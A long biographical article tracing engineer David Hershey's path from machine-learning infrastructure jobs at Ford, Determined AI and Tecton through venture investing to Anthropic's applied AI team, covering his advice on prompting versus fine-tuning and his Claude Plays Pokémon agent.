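# David Hershey's career: from machine-learning infrastructure to Anthropic's applied AI team

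## Education and early jobs at Ford, Determined AI and Tecton

David Hershey is an engineer on the applied AI team at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He helps Anthropic's customers build products with Claude, and he also made Claude Plays Pokémon, a public livestream of the model playing through a 1996 video game. Before joining Anthropic, he spent several years working on machine-learning infrastructure, meaning the data stores, computing clusters and software needed to train a model and keep it running.

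### Some terms

Claude is a large language model, an AI system that developers train on a very large amount of text and that then answers written instructions. Hershey briefly described the training in Neptune's *What Does GPT-3 Mean For the Future of MLOps?* (2024), an interview he recorded in February 2023. He said that developers download nearly all the text on the public internet and train the model to predict it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model he was discussing, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a way to send email or run a program. It works on a task over many steps and sees the result of each step before choosing the next.

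There are three common ways to get a model to do a particular job, such as sorting a company's customer complaints by topic. The company could train a new model from scratch on thousands of complaints that already have the right topic attached, so that it learns to reproduce those labels. It could fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, which means continuing the training on its own complaints to adjust the parameters for this job. Or it could prompt an existing model, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The company writes an instruction ("put this complaint under one of these five headings"), pastes in the complaint and reads the answer.

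When Hershey started work, getting a model for a particular job usually meant training one. MLOps (machine-learning operations), the work of getting models into use and keeping them working, grew up around that. A fraud-detection model becomes less accurate as thieves change their habits, so someone has to monitor it, retrain it on newer data and swap in the new version. In a 2020 blog post for Determined AI, *Lightning-fast ML pipelines with Determined and Kubeflow*, Hershey estimated that a team with more than ten models soon runs out of time to do this by hand.

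### Michigan and Stanford

Hershey has a BS in aerospace engineering from the University of Michigan and an MS in computer science from Stanford, according to *David Hershey*, a profile on the website of the machine-learning podcast TWIML. At Stanford he concentrated on artificial intelligence and machine learning. His published biographies give no year for either degree.

In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview about the livestream, Hershey recalled taking a computer vision class with Andrej Karpathy, who later ran AI work at Tesla. One assignment was to write gradient descent from scratch. This procedure, which trains most modern models, calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the model's error, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

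TensorFlow, Google's free library for building and training models, had just come out, so students could easily have avoided writing any of this themselves, but Karpathy made them write it. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, which would put the class at around 2016. Hershey credits the assignment with about 30 percent of how he understands machine learning, though that is obviously a rough figure. He brought it up when the interviewer asked why he had built his own agent for the Pokémon project instead of using an existing one, and he answered that he learns by building things.

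### Ford

Hershey began his career at Ford Motor Company, according to the author note in *Bigger than just generative AI* (2022), an article he wrote for Unusual Ventures, the venture fund he later joined. In the Neptune interview, he said Ford wanted to use machine learning on data from its vehicles but initially didn't have the data in any usable form. Engineers first had to connect equipment to the cars to transmit readings, then build a data lake, a single large store for raw data of every kind, to hold them. Ford then had to hire people to sort through the lake and make its contents usable before anybody could train a model. "The blocker of doing any ML was changing cars and building data lakes," he said.

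He told this story to contrast it with language models, which let a startup have something working on its first day with no data of its own, so he may have exaggerated a little. Still, it's a believable picture of machine learning at a manufacturer in the late 2010s. He also remembered people at Ford thinking a lot about "democratizing" data, or letting people across the company work with it. About five years later, he judged that this had been mostly talk.

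Makai's *David Hershey* summarises a staff profile that Tecton, a later employer, published in December 2021, and mentions that Hershey evaluated software vendors as part of his job at Ford. He later spent years working for vendors himself.

Sources differ on his job at Ford. The earliest dated biography, which accompanies the MLOps Community podcast episode *MLOps Meetup #36* (2020), describes him as a machine-learning engineer who led the development of Ford's machine-learning platform, the shared system on which a company's data scientists train and run their models. TWIML and the host of the Neptune interview both introduced him as the platform's product manager. His profile on The Org, from his time as an investor, lists him as a machine-learning engineer. The Unusual Ventures note gives no title but credits him with starting Ford's machine-learning infrastructure team.

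An engineer builds the platform, and a product manager decides what it should do and for whom. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, since Hershey could have held one job and then the other, or done both on a small new team, and a person can start a team under almost any title. These explanations are guesses, however. None of the biographies comes from Ford, and most are probably based on Hershey's own wording, so two that agree are only slightly better evidence than one.

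No public source gives the month Hershey joined or left Ford. He told Neptune in February 2023 that he had spent "five or six years" on machine-learning infrastructure, which suggests he started at Ford in 2017 or 2018 if he began that work there. He had left by August 2020, when his name appeared on Determined AI's blog.

### Determined AI

Determined AI made software for training deep-learning models, which are built from many layers of simple calculating units. The core of the software was open source and free to install. Determined AI's *How to Build an Enterprise Deep Learning Platform, Part Two* describes the problem this software addressed. A deep-learning model can take weeks to train, and a team often needs dozens of training runs to find good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each gradient descent step). This is manageable on one machine, but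 a team that moves to a cluster of machines ends up writing more code to deal with the cluster than to build models.

The software took over that part by spreading a training run across many graphics processors, searching for good settings automatically, and recording each run's inputs and results.

Most of the biographies give Hershey's title there as solutions engineer, while The Org lists him as a solutions architect. Both titles describe much the same job, in which an engineer at a software vendor helps customers fit the product into their existing systems. The Unusual Ventures note describes both this job and the next one as helping MLOps teams adopt the technology.

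Some of that help came in articles. Determined AI's blog index lists three with Hershey as sole author, dated 11 August, 10 September and 10 November 2020. Each shows how to connect Determined to other tools a customer might already be using.

Hershey's August 2020 piece for Determined AI deals with a problem similar to the one at Ford. When a growing team keeps collecting, relabelling and reprocessing its data while also changing the model and its settings, nobody can tell which change made the results better or worse. Hershey prepared the images with Spark, a program for processing very large datasets, and used Delta Lake to save each state of the data as a numbered version. Determined then trained the model on whichever version the user named in a configuration file.

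In September he went on to the full cycle. The pipeline in that post runs through these steps without anyone watching it:

1. Fetch the model's code from an online repository.
2. Train the model with Determined.
3. Compare the result with the previous version.
4. If the new one is better, record it as the current version.
5. Put the best model online, where other programs can send it data and get predictions back.

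The sample code loads a component from an account named "davidhershey", so he seems to have written at least some of the connecting code himself. On 4 October he discussed similar material and gave a live demonstration as a guest on the MLOps Community podcast.

On 30 November 2020, Determined AI published *Data Scientists Don't Care About Kubernetes*, by Hershey and his colleague Neil Conway. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of computers. Many companies manage their hardware with it, so they also want to train models on it. Hershey and Conway accepted that, but objected to tools that make data scientists learn Kubernetes first.

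Their main example was Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes that grew out of Google's internal practice. To train a model with one of its components, a data scientist has to package the code in a container, write a configuration file full of terms like "pods" and "sidecars", and learn a new set of typed commands. They argued that this suits Google because it has many experts in both fields, while most companies have few. They compared the Kubeflow configuration file with one for Determined, which contained terms that data scientists already use, such as learning rates and epochs.

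It's a sales argument, and they admitted as much by heading the last part "An Obvious Shill for Determined". But they praised another part of Kubeflow, the one Hershey had used in his September pipeline, for letting people describe their work in ordinary Python code. The general claim that good tools separate the engineering from the science doesn't depend on whether Determined was the best such tool.

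That article is also the last dated trace of Hershey at the company. Neither a start date nor an end date is public.

### Tecton

By December 2021, about a year after the Kubernetes article, he had moved to Tecton, where he was a solutions architect. The Org lists him as senior solutions architect. Tecton sold a feature store, which its co-founder Mike Del Balso described in Software Engineering Radio's *Episode 473 Mike Del Balso on Feature Stores* (2021) as a data platform for the data flows that a machine-learning application needs in live use. Del Balso had earlier led product management for Uber's machine-learning platform.

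In fraud detection, for example, a bank has a moment to accept or refuse a card payment. The payment itself contains little information beyond the amount, shop and time. A model can judge it much better if it also has the number of payments made with the card in the past hour, the owner's usual spending, and the distance from the last purchase. Each of these facts is a feature, which the bank has to calculate from its records. To train the model, the bank needs the features as they stood at the moment of each past payment, going back months or years, but to judge a new payment it needs the current values within a fraction of a second.

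Without a feature store, a company tends to build two separate systems to supply features, one for training and one for live use. If they calculate a feature slightly differently, the model receives different values in use than it did in training. A feature store holds one definition of each feature and supplies values for both purposes. Its offline part keeps the history for training, and its online part keeps the latest values ready for instant lookup.

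Looking back in the Neptune interview, Hershey said that the hard part of fraud detection, recommendation and credit scoring is the data, not the machine learning. The system has to look up many small facts about every user very quickly, such as the last five things they bought. He expected language models to change this work very little.

According to TWIML, his job at Tecton was to help customers add a feature store to their own systems. The Org reports that he consulted with hundreds of organizations. The dates of his previous and next jobs leave at most two years at Tecton, so even two hundred organizations would mean about two new ones a week. Many of these consultations were presumably short conversations rather than long projects.

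He also continued to write. On 20 January 2022 Tecton published his article of about 2,900 words, which Plushcap's *Building a Feature Store* summarises. The article describes the parts a company would need to build its own feature store, including offline and online stores, a registry of features, systems to do the calculations, access controls and monitoring. A reader could easily conclude from the long list that buying one would be simpler, which would probably have suited Tecton.

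The best surviving example of the work is a demonstration from 14 June 2022, MLOps Community's *Building a Movie Recommendation System on Tecton with Snowflake* (2022). Tecton's product could work directly on data in Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and query their data. In the demonstration, Hershey built a film recommender in three stages, each more responsive than the last.

In the first stage, the system works out a list of films for every viewer in a daily batch and saves it for the website to look up. This is cheap to run and hard to break, but someone who signs up at noon gets no personal recommendations until the next run.

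In the second stage, the model runs online when the viewer makes a request, but it still uses features from the last batch. The site can now respond to the request itself, for instance to the film whose page the viewer has open, though its data on the viewer's habits may be a day old.

The third stage brings in real-time features. If the viewer finished a horror film a minute ago, that can count in the next suggestion.

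A film site could stop at any of the three and still have a product, but a bank looking for fraud can't, because a thief may have finished using a stolen card long before the next daily batch. Customers like that are why a company like Tecton could charge for speed. The order of the demonstration also suits a sales engineer, because it starts with something a customer's data team could nearly do already and adds the difficult parts one at a time.

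Hershey's start and end dates at Tecton aren't public either. By 1 December 2022 he was writing as an investor at Unusual Ventures.

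## Venture investing and the move to Anthropic

### Unusual Ventures

Hershey joined Unusual Ventures, a seed-stage venture fund, in September 2022. Seed-stage funds buy shares in very young companies, often before they have anything to sell, and make money if a few of them become valuable. He announced the job on 26 September in Unusual Ventures' *Engineering the future* (2022), giving his title as vice president and his field as infrastructure software for data and machine learning. A vice president at a venture fund usually ranks below the partners, but Hershey told Neptune in February 2023 that he led all of the fund's work in this field.

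The reasons he gave came from his earlier jobs. He argued that programmers had good tools for writing software, but almost everyone who worked with data still hit some gap in their tools that forced them to deal directly with clusters and low-level code. He expected companies founded in the next five years to close that gap. He also liked that Unusual had its own staff to help technical founders with marketing, sales and recruiting.

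The announcement doesn't mention language models. About two months later he was writing about little else.

Hershey's public biographies don't name any company he backed. In the Neptune interview he recommended several young companies and projects that made tools for language models, including LangChain, Humanloop and HoneyHive, but he didn't describe any of them as one of the fund's investments. He wasn't at the fund long, so he may not have made many investments.

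His departure date is less certain than his arrival date. His last dated article for the fund is from 8 March 2023. Neptune released the interview as a podcast on 26 April with notes that still listed him as a vice president, but it had been recorded two months earlier. NFX, a venture firm with an online directory of investors, lists him at Unusual from 2022 to 2023. These dates put his stay at between five and about fifteen months.

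The NFX profile may also explain why accounts of his time at Ford conflict. It lists three consecutive jobs there: machine learning scientist from 2017, technical expert in corporate strategy from 2018, and product manager for the machine-learning platform from 2019 to 2020. If that's right, the biographies that call him an engineer and those that call him a product manager are probably describing different years. It isn't clear who filled in the profile, though.

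### The December 2022 article

Hershey's article *Bigger than just generative AI* appeared on the Unusual Ventures site on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had presumably written it earlier, since his examples of popular models are GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Investors were already putting large sums into "generative AI", the common name for models that produce text or pictures. Hershey thought the name had narrowed people's ideas. He had met founders and investors who considered only products in which the user asks for content and gets it.

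He distinguished two ways to build a product on such a model. A company can let users generate text themselves, as a tool for writing advertisements does, or it can use generated text inside the product, where users may never see it. He guessed that the second market would be even larger, but gave no figures.

The difference is clearest in what Hershey called data interfaces. If a sales manager asks which region grew fastest this quarter, a language model can turn the question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The software then runs the query and shows the manager only the name of the region, not the text the model generated. GitHub Copilot, by contrast, shows programmers the code it generates because code is what they want. Hershey argued that the same ability can become a quite different product depending on how much of the output the company shows.

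Hershey also gave search as an example. People usually search for a meaning, but a search engine that matches words will miss a document that expresses the same idea in different words. Language models are good at recognising that two differently worded texts are about the same thing. Hershey suggested that a customer-support team could use one to find earlier complaints similar to a new one, and that a salesperson could quickly find the relevant part of old meeting notes.

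The remaining example was task automation. A program that operates other software has to interpret what is on the screen, which had always been difficult to automate. Hershey thought language models could do this wherever the screen could be described in words, and pointed to a demonstration by Adept, a startup whose model operated software for the user. He also saw room for smaller versions inside a single application to help people navigate it.

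Hiding the generated text also hides its mistakes. If the model writes the wrong query, the sales manager gets the wrong region and has no way to notice. Hershey acknowledged that people might not trust generated SQL for important decisions, but said many questions about data aren't that important. That's true, but a figure someone looked up out of curiosity can easily end up in a budget.

He also overstated the models' knowledge, calling them an incredible database with almost everything on the public internet indexed. A model trained to predict text keeps no index of its training text, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

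### Views on language models in early 2023

He dealt with that weakness two months later in Unusual Ventures' *DevTools for language models* (2023), which he wrote with Diego Oppenheimer, who had also worked on machine-learning tools. They described a remedy that developers were already using:

1. Turn each of the company's documents into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Store the lists in a database that can find similar ones.
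3. When a question comes in, find the documents closest to it in meaning.
4. Paste those documents into the prompt, so that the model can take its answer from them.

This makes a model less likely to make things up, although Hershey and Oppenheimer wrote as though it would prevent that entirely. A model can still misread a document or ignore it.

Most of the article discusses which tools developers would need, and when. For the first version of a feature, they needed help writing prompts and finding documents. Labelling data, fine-tuning and monitoring could wait for the second version, which few teams had reached. Earlier machine learning projects had to start with data. "If you don't have data, you cannot participate," they wrote, and they blamed this kind of complexity for large companies' slow adoption of machine learning. Because nearly any developer could build on a language model without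 collecting much data, they expected the market for tools to mature very quickly. They had an interest in saying so, and ended the article by asking founders of tool companies to get in touch.

Hershey made the argument more personally in the Neptune interview, recorded on 28 February 2023. The company that makes a hosted model runs it on its own machines, and customers send it text over the internet and get text back. They don't have to train the model, maintain the hardware or track versions, which is much of the work Hershey had spent five or six years helping people do.

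He used GPT-3 to show how much work that saves. A graphics processor has to hold a model's parameters in memory to run it. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format. The largest processor Hershey knew of had 80 gigabytes of memory, so anyone running the model would have to split it across at least five processors and make them work together on every answer, which he called a nightmare. He advised against hosting a model that size unless there was no other choice. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes, so it fits on one processor, and he thought models in that range were the most promising for anyone who had to run their own.

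A listener asked whether GPT-3 was an opportunity or a risk for people who worked in MLOps. Hershey said it was both. If fewer companies trained models, there would be less of the old work, but there were already far too few specialists, so he didn't expect a surplus. An engineer who used to deploy a data scientist's model could now build the whole product alone, and he said that perhaps the data scientist should be the one to worry.

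He was less optimistic about checking the results. If a model only decides whether a picture shows a cat, it's easy to count how often the answer is yes and notice when that changes. It's much harder to measure whether a sentence is accurate, friendly and free of bias. Some teams tracked whether users accepted the text or clicked away, which he considered a crude measure. The most common way he had heard of to test a new version before release was to try five or six prompts and look at the answers. He called that bold and didn't think the practice would last.

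He singled out agents among the uses he had seen, calling them "one of the coolest things going on right now", but said the work was still at an early stage.

He also encouraged listeners to build something themselves. "I'm barely technical anymore," he said, but while working as an investor he had made four or five small applications in his spare time. One summarized his calls from the transcripts, and another answered questions about a research paper. His example is weaker evidence that listeners could do the same than he made it sound, because he had a master's degree in computer science and had been publishing pipeline code less than three years earlier.

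A week later, he wrote about speed in Unusual Ventures' *The ChatGPT API changes the game* (2023). OpenAI had just made the model behind ChatGPT available to developers at a tenth of the price of its earlier text models. According to informal reports, it was also five to ten times faster. Hershey thought the speed might matter more than the price, because an agent has to call the model many times in a row. Ten calls at five seconds each take 50 seconds, by which time the user is doing something else, but at half a second each they take only five seconds. He cited a 2006 finding by Google that an extra half-second of delay cut traffic and revenue by 20 percent.

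Faster calls would also help developers, who have to run a long chain of calls repeatedly to debug it. Hershey said that more capable models make new uses possible and faster ones make them feasible. He saw no reason models couldn't become another ten times faster.

He expected "fun innovations in the next few months", but useful agents took longer. In the 2025 interview with MLOps Community, he said coding agents took off in the second half of 2024, especially with the release of a better Claude model that October. That suggests the agents of early 2023 were held back more by what the models could do than by how long they took.

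### Joining Anthropic

Hershey's next post after Unusual seems to have been at Anthos Capital, another investment firm. An NFX profile lists an "AI Residency" there that began in 2023, and the other jobs on the profile leave little doubt that this is the same David Hershey. The profile doesn't describe the residency and still lists it as current, even though it also lists his job at Anthropic. He doesn't appear to have discussed the residency publicly.

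There is no public announcement or exact date for Hershey's move to Anthropic. The best evidence is the MLOps Community interview, recorded about three days after the Pokémon stream began in late February 2025, in which he said he had been at the company for a year. That would put his start in early 2024, if he wasn't rounding much. He was certainly there by June 2024, when he was working with Anthropic's customers and first tried to get Claude to play Pokémon.

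Near the end of the same interview, Hershey explained why he had been so excited to join Anthropic. He said he had spent years helping people build systems that were very hard to get right, and now customers could put some words in and get some words out.

Hershey made this remark in passing a year after the event, and people tend to give neater reasons for their decisions in hindsight. But it matches what he told Neptune in February 2023, about a year before he joined Anthropic. The host also recalled Hershey saying, early in the language-model boom, that millions of ordinary developers could now use AI, compared with at most a million machine-learning engineers. The host had doubted this at the time. Asked in 2025 whether he still believed it, Hershey said he was more convinced than ever.

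He also said that companies wanting to use machine learning once had to work out how to run their own graphics processors, but could now pay for each request. Some had needed convincing, he said, because they had put so much effort into their own infrastructure.

None of this explains why he chose Anthropic. OpenAI also sold access to a hosted model, and he discussed its models most in early 2023. Anthropic doesn't come up in the Neptune interview or in the text of his articles for Unusual. There is no public account of how he was hired, who approached whom, or whether he considered other companies.

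## Work with Anthropic's customers

Hershey's job at Anthropic is a lot like his jobs at Determined AI and Tecton, because he again spends much of his time on customers' problems.

### The applied AI team

The applied AI team belongs to the commercial side of Anthropic. The company lists *Product Engineer, Applied AI, Digital Natives Business*, a job notice for one of the team's engineers, under Sales. In *Recruiter, Applied AI*, a notice for someone to do the team's hiring, Anthropic places the post in "go-to-market", the business term for selling a product and getting customers to use it, and describes the team as pre-sales architects and technical advisors for large enterprises. Pre-sales engineers work with customers still deciding whether to buy.

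The product engineer works with a customer from those early conversations to the launch, advising on design, building prototypes, reviewing code, running workshops and helping write evaluations, which are sets of test cases with a way to score the model's answers. Part of the team's work is therefore to replace the quick look at a few answers that Hershey had found so common in 2023. Anthropic also expects these engineers to report problems customers keep having, write about their methods and speak at conferences, so Hershey's interviews are presumably part of his job.

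AI Engineer's *Anthropic for VPs of AI* (2025), an account of a talk by Hershey's colleague Alexander Bricken and Joe Bayley from go-to-market, describes Anthropic's work with Intercom, whose customer-service agent, Fin, ran on a competing model at the time. An applied AI lead and Intercom's data scientists spent two weeks comparing Fin's hardest prompt with a version rewritten for Claude. The results were encouraging, so they spent about two more months on other prompts. Bayley said that Claude then beat the existing model on Intercom's own benchmarks, and Intercom switched to Claude and launched Fin 2.

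Anthropic put about ten weeks of engineering help into winning one customer, and the work was on prompts, not on training a model. It's not clear whether Hershey was the lead.

The team has since taken on smaller customers too. In March 2026, Anthropic advertised for engineers to advise startups in *Applied AI Engineer (Startups)* (2026). In May, the team ran workshops in San Francisco for independent developers and founders, according to Anthropic's *Code with Claude* (2026).

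### Hershey's titles

Hershey was working with customers in applied AI when he took part in a video discussion about prompts in September 2024, according to *27 Prompt Engineering Tips from Expert Prompt Engineers at Anthropic*. In March 2025, MLOps Community listed him as a member of technical staff, a broad title at AI companies that indicates little about rank. The host said Hershey was leading a team that worked on fine-tuning. Hershey didn't correct him, and described his job as helping people with fine-tuning.

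A month later, Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* described him as a member of the go-to-market team who helped clients create their own agents. This fits Anthropic's job postings and doesn't conflict with the fine-tuning role. TechCrunch called him an "AI researcher" that September, which is harder to reconcile with a team that hires through sales, although some of his fine-tuning work was close to research.

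By then he had apparently moved into a more senior role. Hayden Field of The Verge introduced him as the leader of the applied AI team in *The good, the bad, and the future of AI agents*, a podcast episode from 2 October 2025. The Wall Street Journal called him "applied AI lead" in January 2026, according to iPhone in Canada's *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are the Newest Test for Advanced AI*.

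The two descriptions may not mean the same thing. Bricken and Bayley's "applied AI lead" at Intercom ran a single project, and Anthropic's *Manager, Applied AI Engineering* advertises a job leading only the engineers who serve enterprise technology customers. Hershey could lead the whole team or one part of it. No later title seems to be public, so his role in late 2026 is uncertain.

### Why he told customers to work on their prompts

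Hershey explained his approach to customers most fully in the early 2025 interview with MLOps Community. The host had recently held a discussion about fine-tuning with Nvidia, where participants told him that improving a prompt gave them more for much less effort. He asked Hershey whether fine-tuning was worth the trouble. Hershey said the participants were right in the vast majority of cases, and that he spent more time steering people away from fine-tuning than towards it.

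His main reason was speed. Suppose a company wants Claude to sort complaints by topic and has 300 old complaints already labeled correctly. An engineer can change a sentence in the prompt, run all 300 through the model and see whether the score went up. Hershey estimated that this cycle takes about ten minutes, even with a large set of tests. A single attempt at fine-tuning can take weeks, because the engineer first has to gather training data.

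Fine-tuning may also make a model worse. Hershey said he had put a lot of data into models and had "watched the models get worse more often than they get better", though many customers assumed that training a model on all their data was sure to improve it. Examples that teach a model one task can damage its performance on others, and it's hard to know in advance which examples will help. Bricken gave customers a similar warning and compared fine-tuning to brain surgery, according to AI Engineer.

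Hershey usually began by asking how much work a customer had put into improving the prompt. Some had improved it as far as they could, but many had got stuck partway and thought it couldn't get any better. If the model lacked some knowledge, the customer could put the relevant documents in the prompt, which was much easier than trying to add the knowledge through training.

In a September 2024 discussion with his colleagues Amanda Askell, Alex Albert and Zack Witten, Hershey had already described why people get stuck writing prompts. They know a great deal about the task that Claude doesn't, and they find it hard to notice what they have left out. *3 AI prompts you can use to be more successful at work* (Fore, 2025) quotes Hershey on how hard it is to "strip away all of the assumptions you have". For example, a manager might ask for "the usual report" without describing what it looks like.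 Anthropic's test is to give the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because if the colleague can't follow it, Claude probably can't either.

This advice suits Anthropic, which charges for use of its models and would lose money if a customer trained a small model and ran it elsewhere. But Hershey was arguing against the service his own team provided, and the people at the Nvidia discussion had reached the same conclusion.

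He also thought people who had trained models for a living still had useful skills, once they could "give up control" of gradient descent. They knew how to build a test set, change one thing at a time and record each experiment, which engineers new to language models often had to learn.

### When fine-tuning made sense

Hershey described three situations in which customers might still want to fine-tune.

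The easiest case to justify was a narrow gap in what the model could do. A company might have an unusual kind of document that isn't hard to understand but looks unlike anything in the model's training data, or need answers in an exact format that the model keeps getting slightly wrong. Simple sorting tasks also fall into this category. A set of examples can teach the model the pattern, and Hershey had seen a decent number of customers succeed this way.

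Customers also wanted to make an already strong model better at a particular task. This took up most of Hershey's time, and he advised most companies not to try it. It is the same problem that AI labs hire researchers to solve, and nobody can say at the start which data or training method will work. He thought it could be worthwhile for a company that needed the last 5 percent of performance for its product to work at all or to be better than a competitor's. For everyone else, an ordinary model was usually good enough.

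He was most sceptical about saving money by training a small model to copy a large one. To do this, a company runs the large model on thousands of real requests and trains the small model to give the same answers. If it works, the small model does nearly as well on that task and costs much less to run. Hershey agreed that it could work but called it "a bit of a trap", because a cheaper model that was just as good would probably come out soon anyway.

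### The cost of waiting

The host mentioned a participant in the Nvidia discussion who had cut costs by about 90 percent with a small fine-tuned model. Hershey answered with an example from Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus, a large model, came out in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small one, followed about eight months later. Hershey said Haiku did about as well as Opus on benchmarks and cost "literally a tenth" as much. A customer who had simply waited those eight months could have saved the same 90 percent by switching models.

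Whether waiting is the better choice depends on how much a company spends. Hershey guessed that training a small replacement might take two or three months. A company spending $100,000 a month on Opus from March would then save $90,000 a month for the five or six months until Haiku arrived. The total, between $450,000 and $540,000, would be more than enough to pay for a small team. A company spending $5,000 a month would save at most $27,000, which wouldn't cover a good engineer's pay for the same project. From November onwards, neither company would have any advantage over one that had waited.

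Hershey accepted that if a company could save $5 million with $1 million of work, it had made $4 million, but he added that the same people might have done something more valuable with their time.

The example makes waiting look safer than it was. In March 2024 no customer could know that a model like Haiku would arrive in November, or what it would cost. Similar benchmark scores also don't guarantee similar results on one company's specific task, which is what a fine-tuned model is trained on. Hershey was speaking from memory and wasn't quite sure which month Haiku had come out, so the "tenth" is best taken as a rough figure.

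Both models are now several generations old, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The pattern continued for a while in a slightly different form. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it charged the same as for Sonnet 4, then only about four months old, and told customers they could simply replace the older model with the new one.

A cheaper option didn't require waiting. Many applications send the same long instructions with every request, and Anthropic can store that text and charge a tenth of the normal input price each time the model reads it again. Bricken recommended this in the talk that AI Engineer recorded. The discount doesn't apply to new text or to the answers, so the total bill falls by less than 90 percent.

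### Agents and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the same early 2025 interview, Hershey said that the customers who had done best with Claude were mostly building agents. He expected agents to take off one industry at a time, as new models became just reliable enough for each industry's work. If an agent makes a small mistake near the end of a long job, the user has to go back through everything to find it, and might as well have done the job alone. An agent suddenly becomes useful once people rarely need to check its work.

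A tiny improvement in a model can make it useful for a new task. Hershey's example was a model that gets slightly better at clicking on the right cell of a spreadsheet. Someone chatting with it would hardly notice, but it could now fill in spreadsheets. He thought legal work and spreadsheet analysis might follow coding, though he said that even with as much information as anyone, he couldn't predict which model would do it.

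Hershey explained one such improvement at Anthropic's 2025 developer conference, using his Pokémon project as the example. The new Claude 4 models could reason between tool calls, according to *Summaries of Talks from Code with Claude Conference 2025* (2025). For instance, an agent that searches a customer's records and finds nothing can work out why before it tries again. The summary lists Hershey as part of Anthropic's "PodAI team", probably a mishearing of "applied AI".

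Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and Hershey was one of the people who presented it to the press. He told TechCrunch that benchmarks alone couldn't capture what the model could do (Zeff, 2025, *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best AI model for coding*). In early trials with some enterprise customers, he said, he had seen it write code on its own for up to 30 hours, during which it built an application, set up databases, bought domain names and carried out a SOC 2 audit. SOC 2 is a standard for how companies protect customers' data. A formal audit has to come from an independent accounting firm, so the model presumably checked its own work against the standard.

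The best-known figures come from *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* (Field, 2025). Anthropic told The Verge that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked by itself for 30 hours on a chat application similar to Slack, written about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it finished. The article quotes two of Hershey's colleagues but not Hershey. It isn't clear whether the 30-hour run was one of the customer trials he described to TechCrunch.

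For comparison, Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* that Anthropic's Opus 4 could work alone for only seven hours when it came out four months earlier. That's a big jump, but Anthropic chose both examples, and the longest run is weak evidence of how often such runs succeed. The line count is also a poor measure of quality. It works out to about 370 lines an hour, far slower than a language model can write, so the model probably spent most of the time testing and rewriting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* leaves out the line count and says only that the company had seen the model stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours.

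Three days after the release, Hershey and Field discussed the chat application on the podcast, as well as the unexpected spread of AI in legal work, one of the fields Hershey had picked out earlier that year. He acknowledged remaining problems, including the difficulty of fitting agents into a company's existing systems and the models' poor spatial awareness.

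## How a side project on Pokémon became a public showcase

Hershey started the Pokémon project in June 2024, around the time Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of his customers were building agents, and he wanted to practise building one himself. He told MLOps Community that a colleague had already connected Claude to Pokémon in a small test, and that he took up the idea because it sounded like the most fun.

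### Why Pokémon

The game is Pokémon Red, which Nintendo released for the Game Boy in 1996. The player explores a fictional region, catches creatures and trains them in battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then has to get through a cave called Victory Road and win a final series of battles.

Pokémon suits a language model because the battles are turn-based and almost nothing else in the game happens until the player presses a button. A model can therefore take fifteen seconds to choose a move without being at a disadvantage.

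Progress in Pokémon is also easy to measure. Most tests of language models at the time scored answers to single questions, which showed little about how a model would handle a long task. Hershey said it was hard to judge the quality of ten hours of a model's work, but a gym badge is a clear result. Video games have a structure in which "progress is often measurable and linear", he said in Inc.'s *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025).

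Engadget traces part of the inspiration to Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream in which 1.16 million people tried to beat Pokémon Red together by typing button presses into a chat box. Inc. mentions a different source, a YouTube video about a model trained specifically to play the game. Hershey wanted to see how Claude handled an unfamiliar environment, so he didn't train it on Pokémon, though it had picked up some facts about the game from its training text, including the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them.

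### How Claude played

Hershey first tried some published designs for agents, including Voyager, an Nvidia project from 2023 that played Minecraft, but he preferred to build his own. He handed much of the programming to Anthropic's coding agent, according to Engadget. His design became simpler over time, and by February 2025 it worked like this:

1. Claude receives a screenshot of the game, along with a few facts that the software reads directly from the game's memory, such as the character's location.
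2. It writes a short passage about the situation and what to do next.
3. It presses a button, or picks a point on the screen and lets a navigation tool walk the character there.
4. The software sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

Claude had the navigation tool and the memory data because it was bad at reading the game's blocky graphics. It often knew which door it wanted to reach but not how many steps up and left the door was. Hershey called the navigation tool the only real simplification he had made. That slightly understates the help, since the memory data also told Claude where it was and a screen overlay helped it make sense of the map.

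Memory was the harder problem, because a language model can only take in a limited amount of text and images at once, known as its context window. In about the first three days of the public run, Claude took 16,884 actions, or roughly one every 15 seconds, and nearly every action produced another screenshot, which was more than any model could hold. Hershey therefore had Claude write a summary after every 30 actions to replace the detailed record of them.

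Details disappear when a model keeps summarising its own summaries, so Claude also had notes that stayed in its prompt, which it could add to, rewrite or delete. If it found on the first day that a certain attack worked well against water Pokémon, it could write that down and still have it on the third day. Hershey said he wasn't sure this was the best way to manage the information.

One weakness of this design is that Claude can write down something false and then rely on it for hours. On its third run it had trouble getting out of Mt. Moon, an early cave, and deliberately let all its Pokémon faint. The game responds to this by moving the player to a Pokémon Center, where the creatures recover. Claude then wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon. This happened even though a second copy of Claude was helping to maintain the notes, a feature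 described by Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*

Hershey also released a basic version of the code for others to use. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, quotes the code's instructions, which describe the same loop of screenshot, memory data and action.

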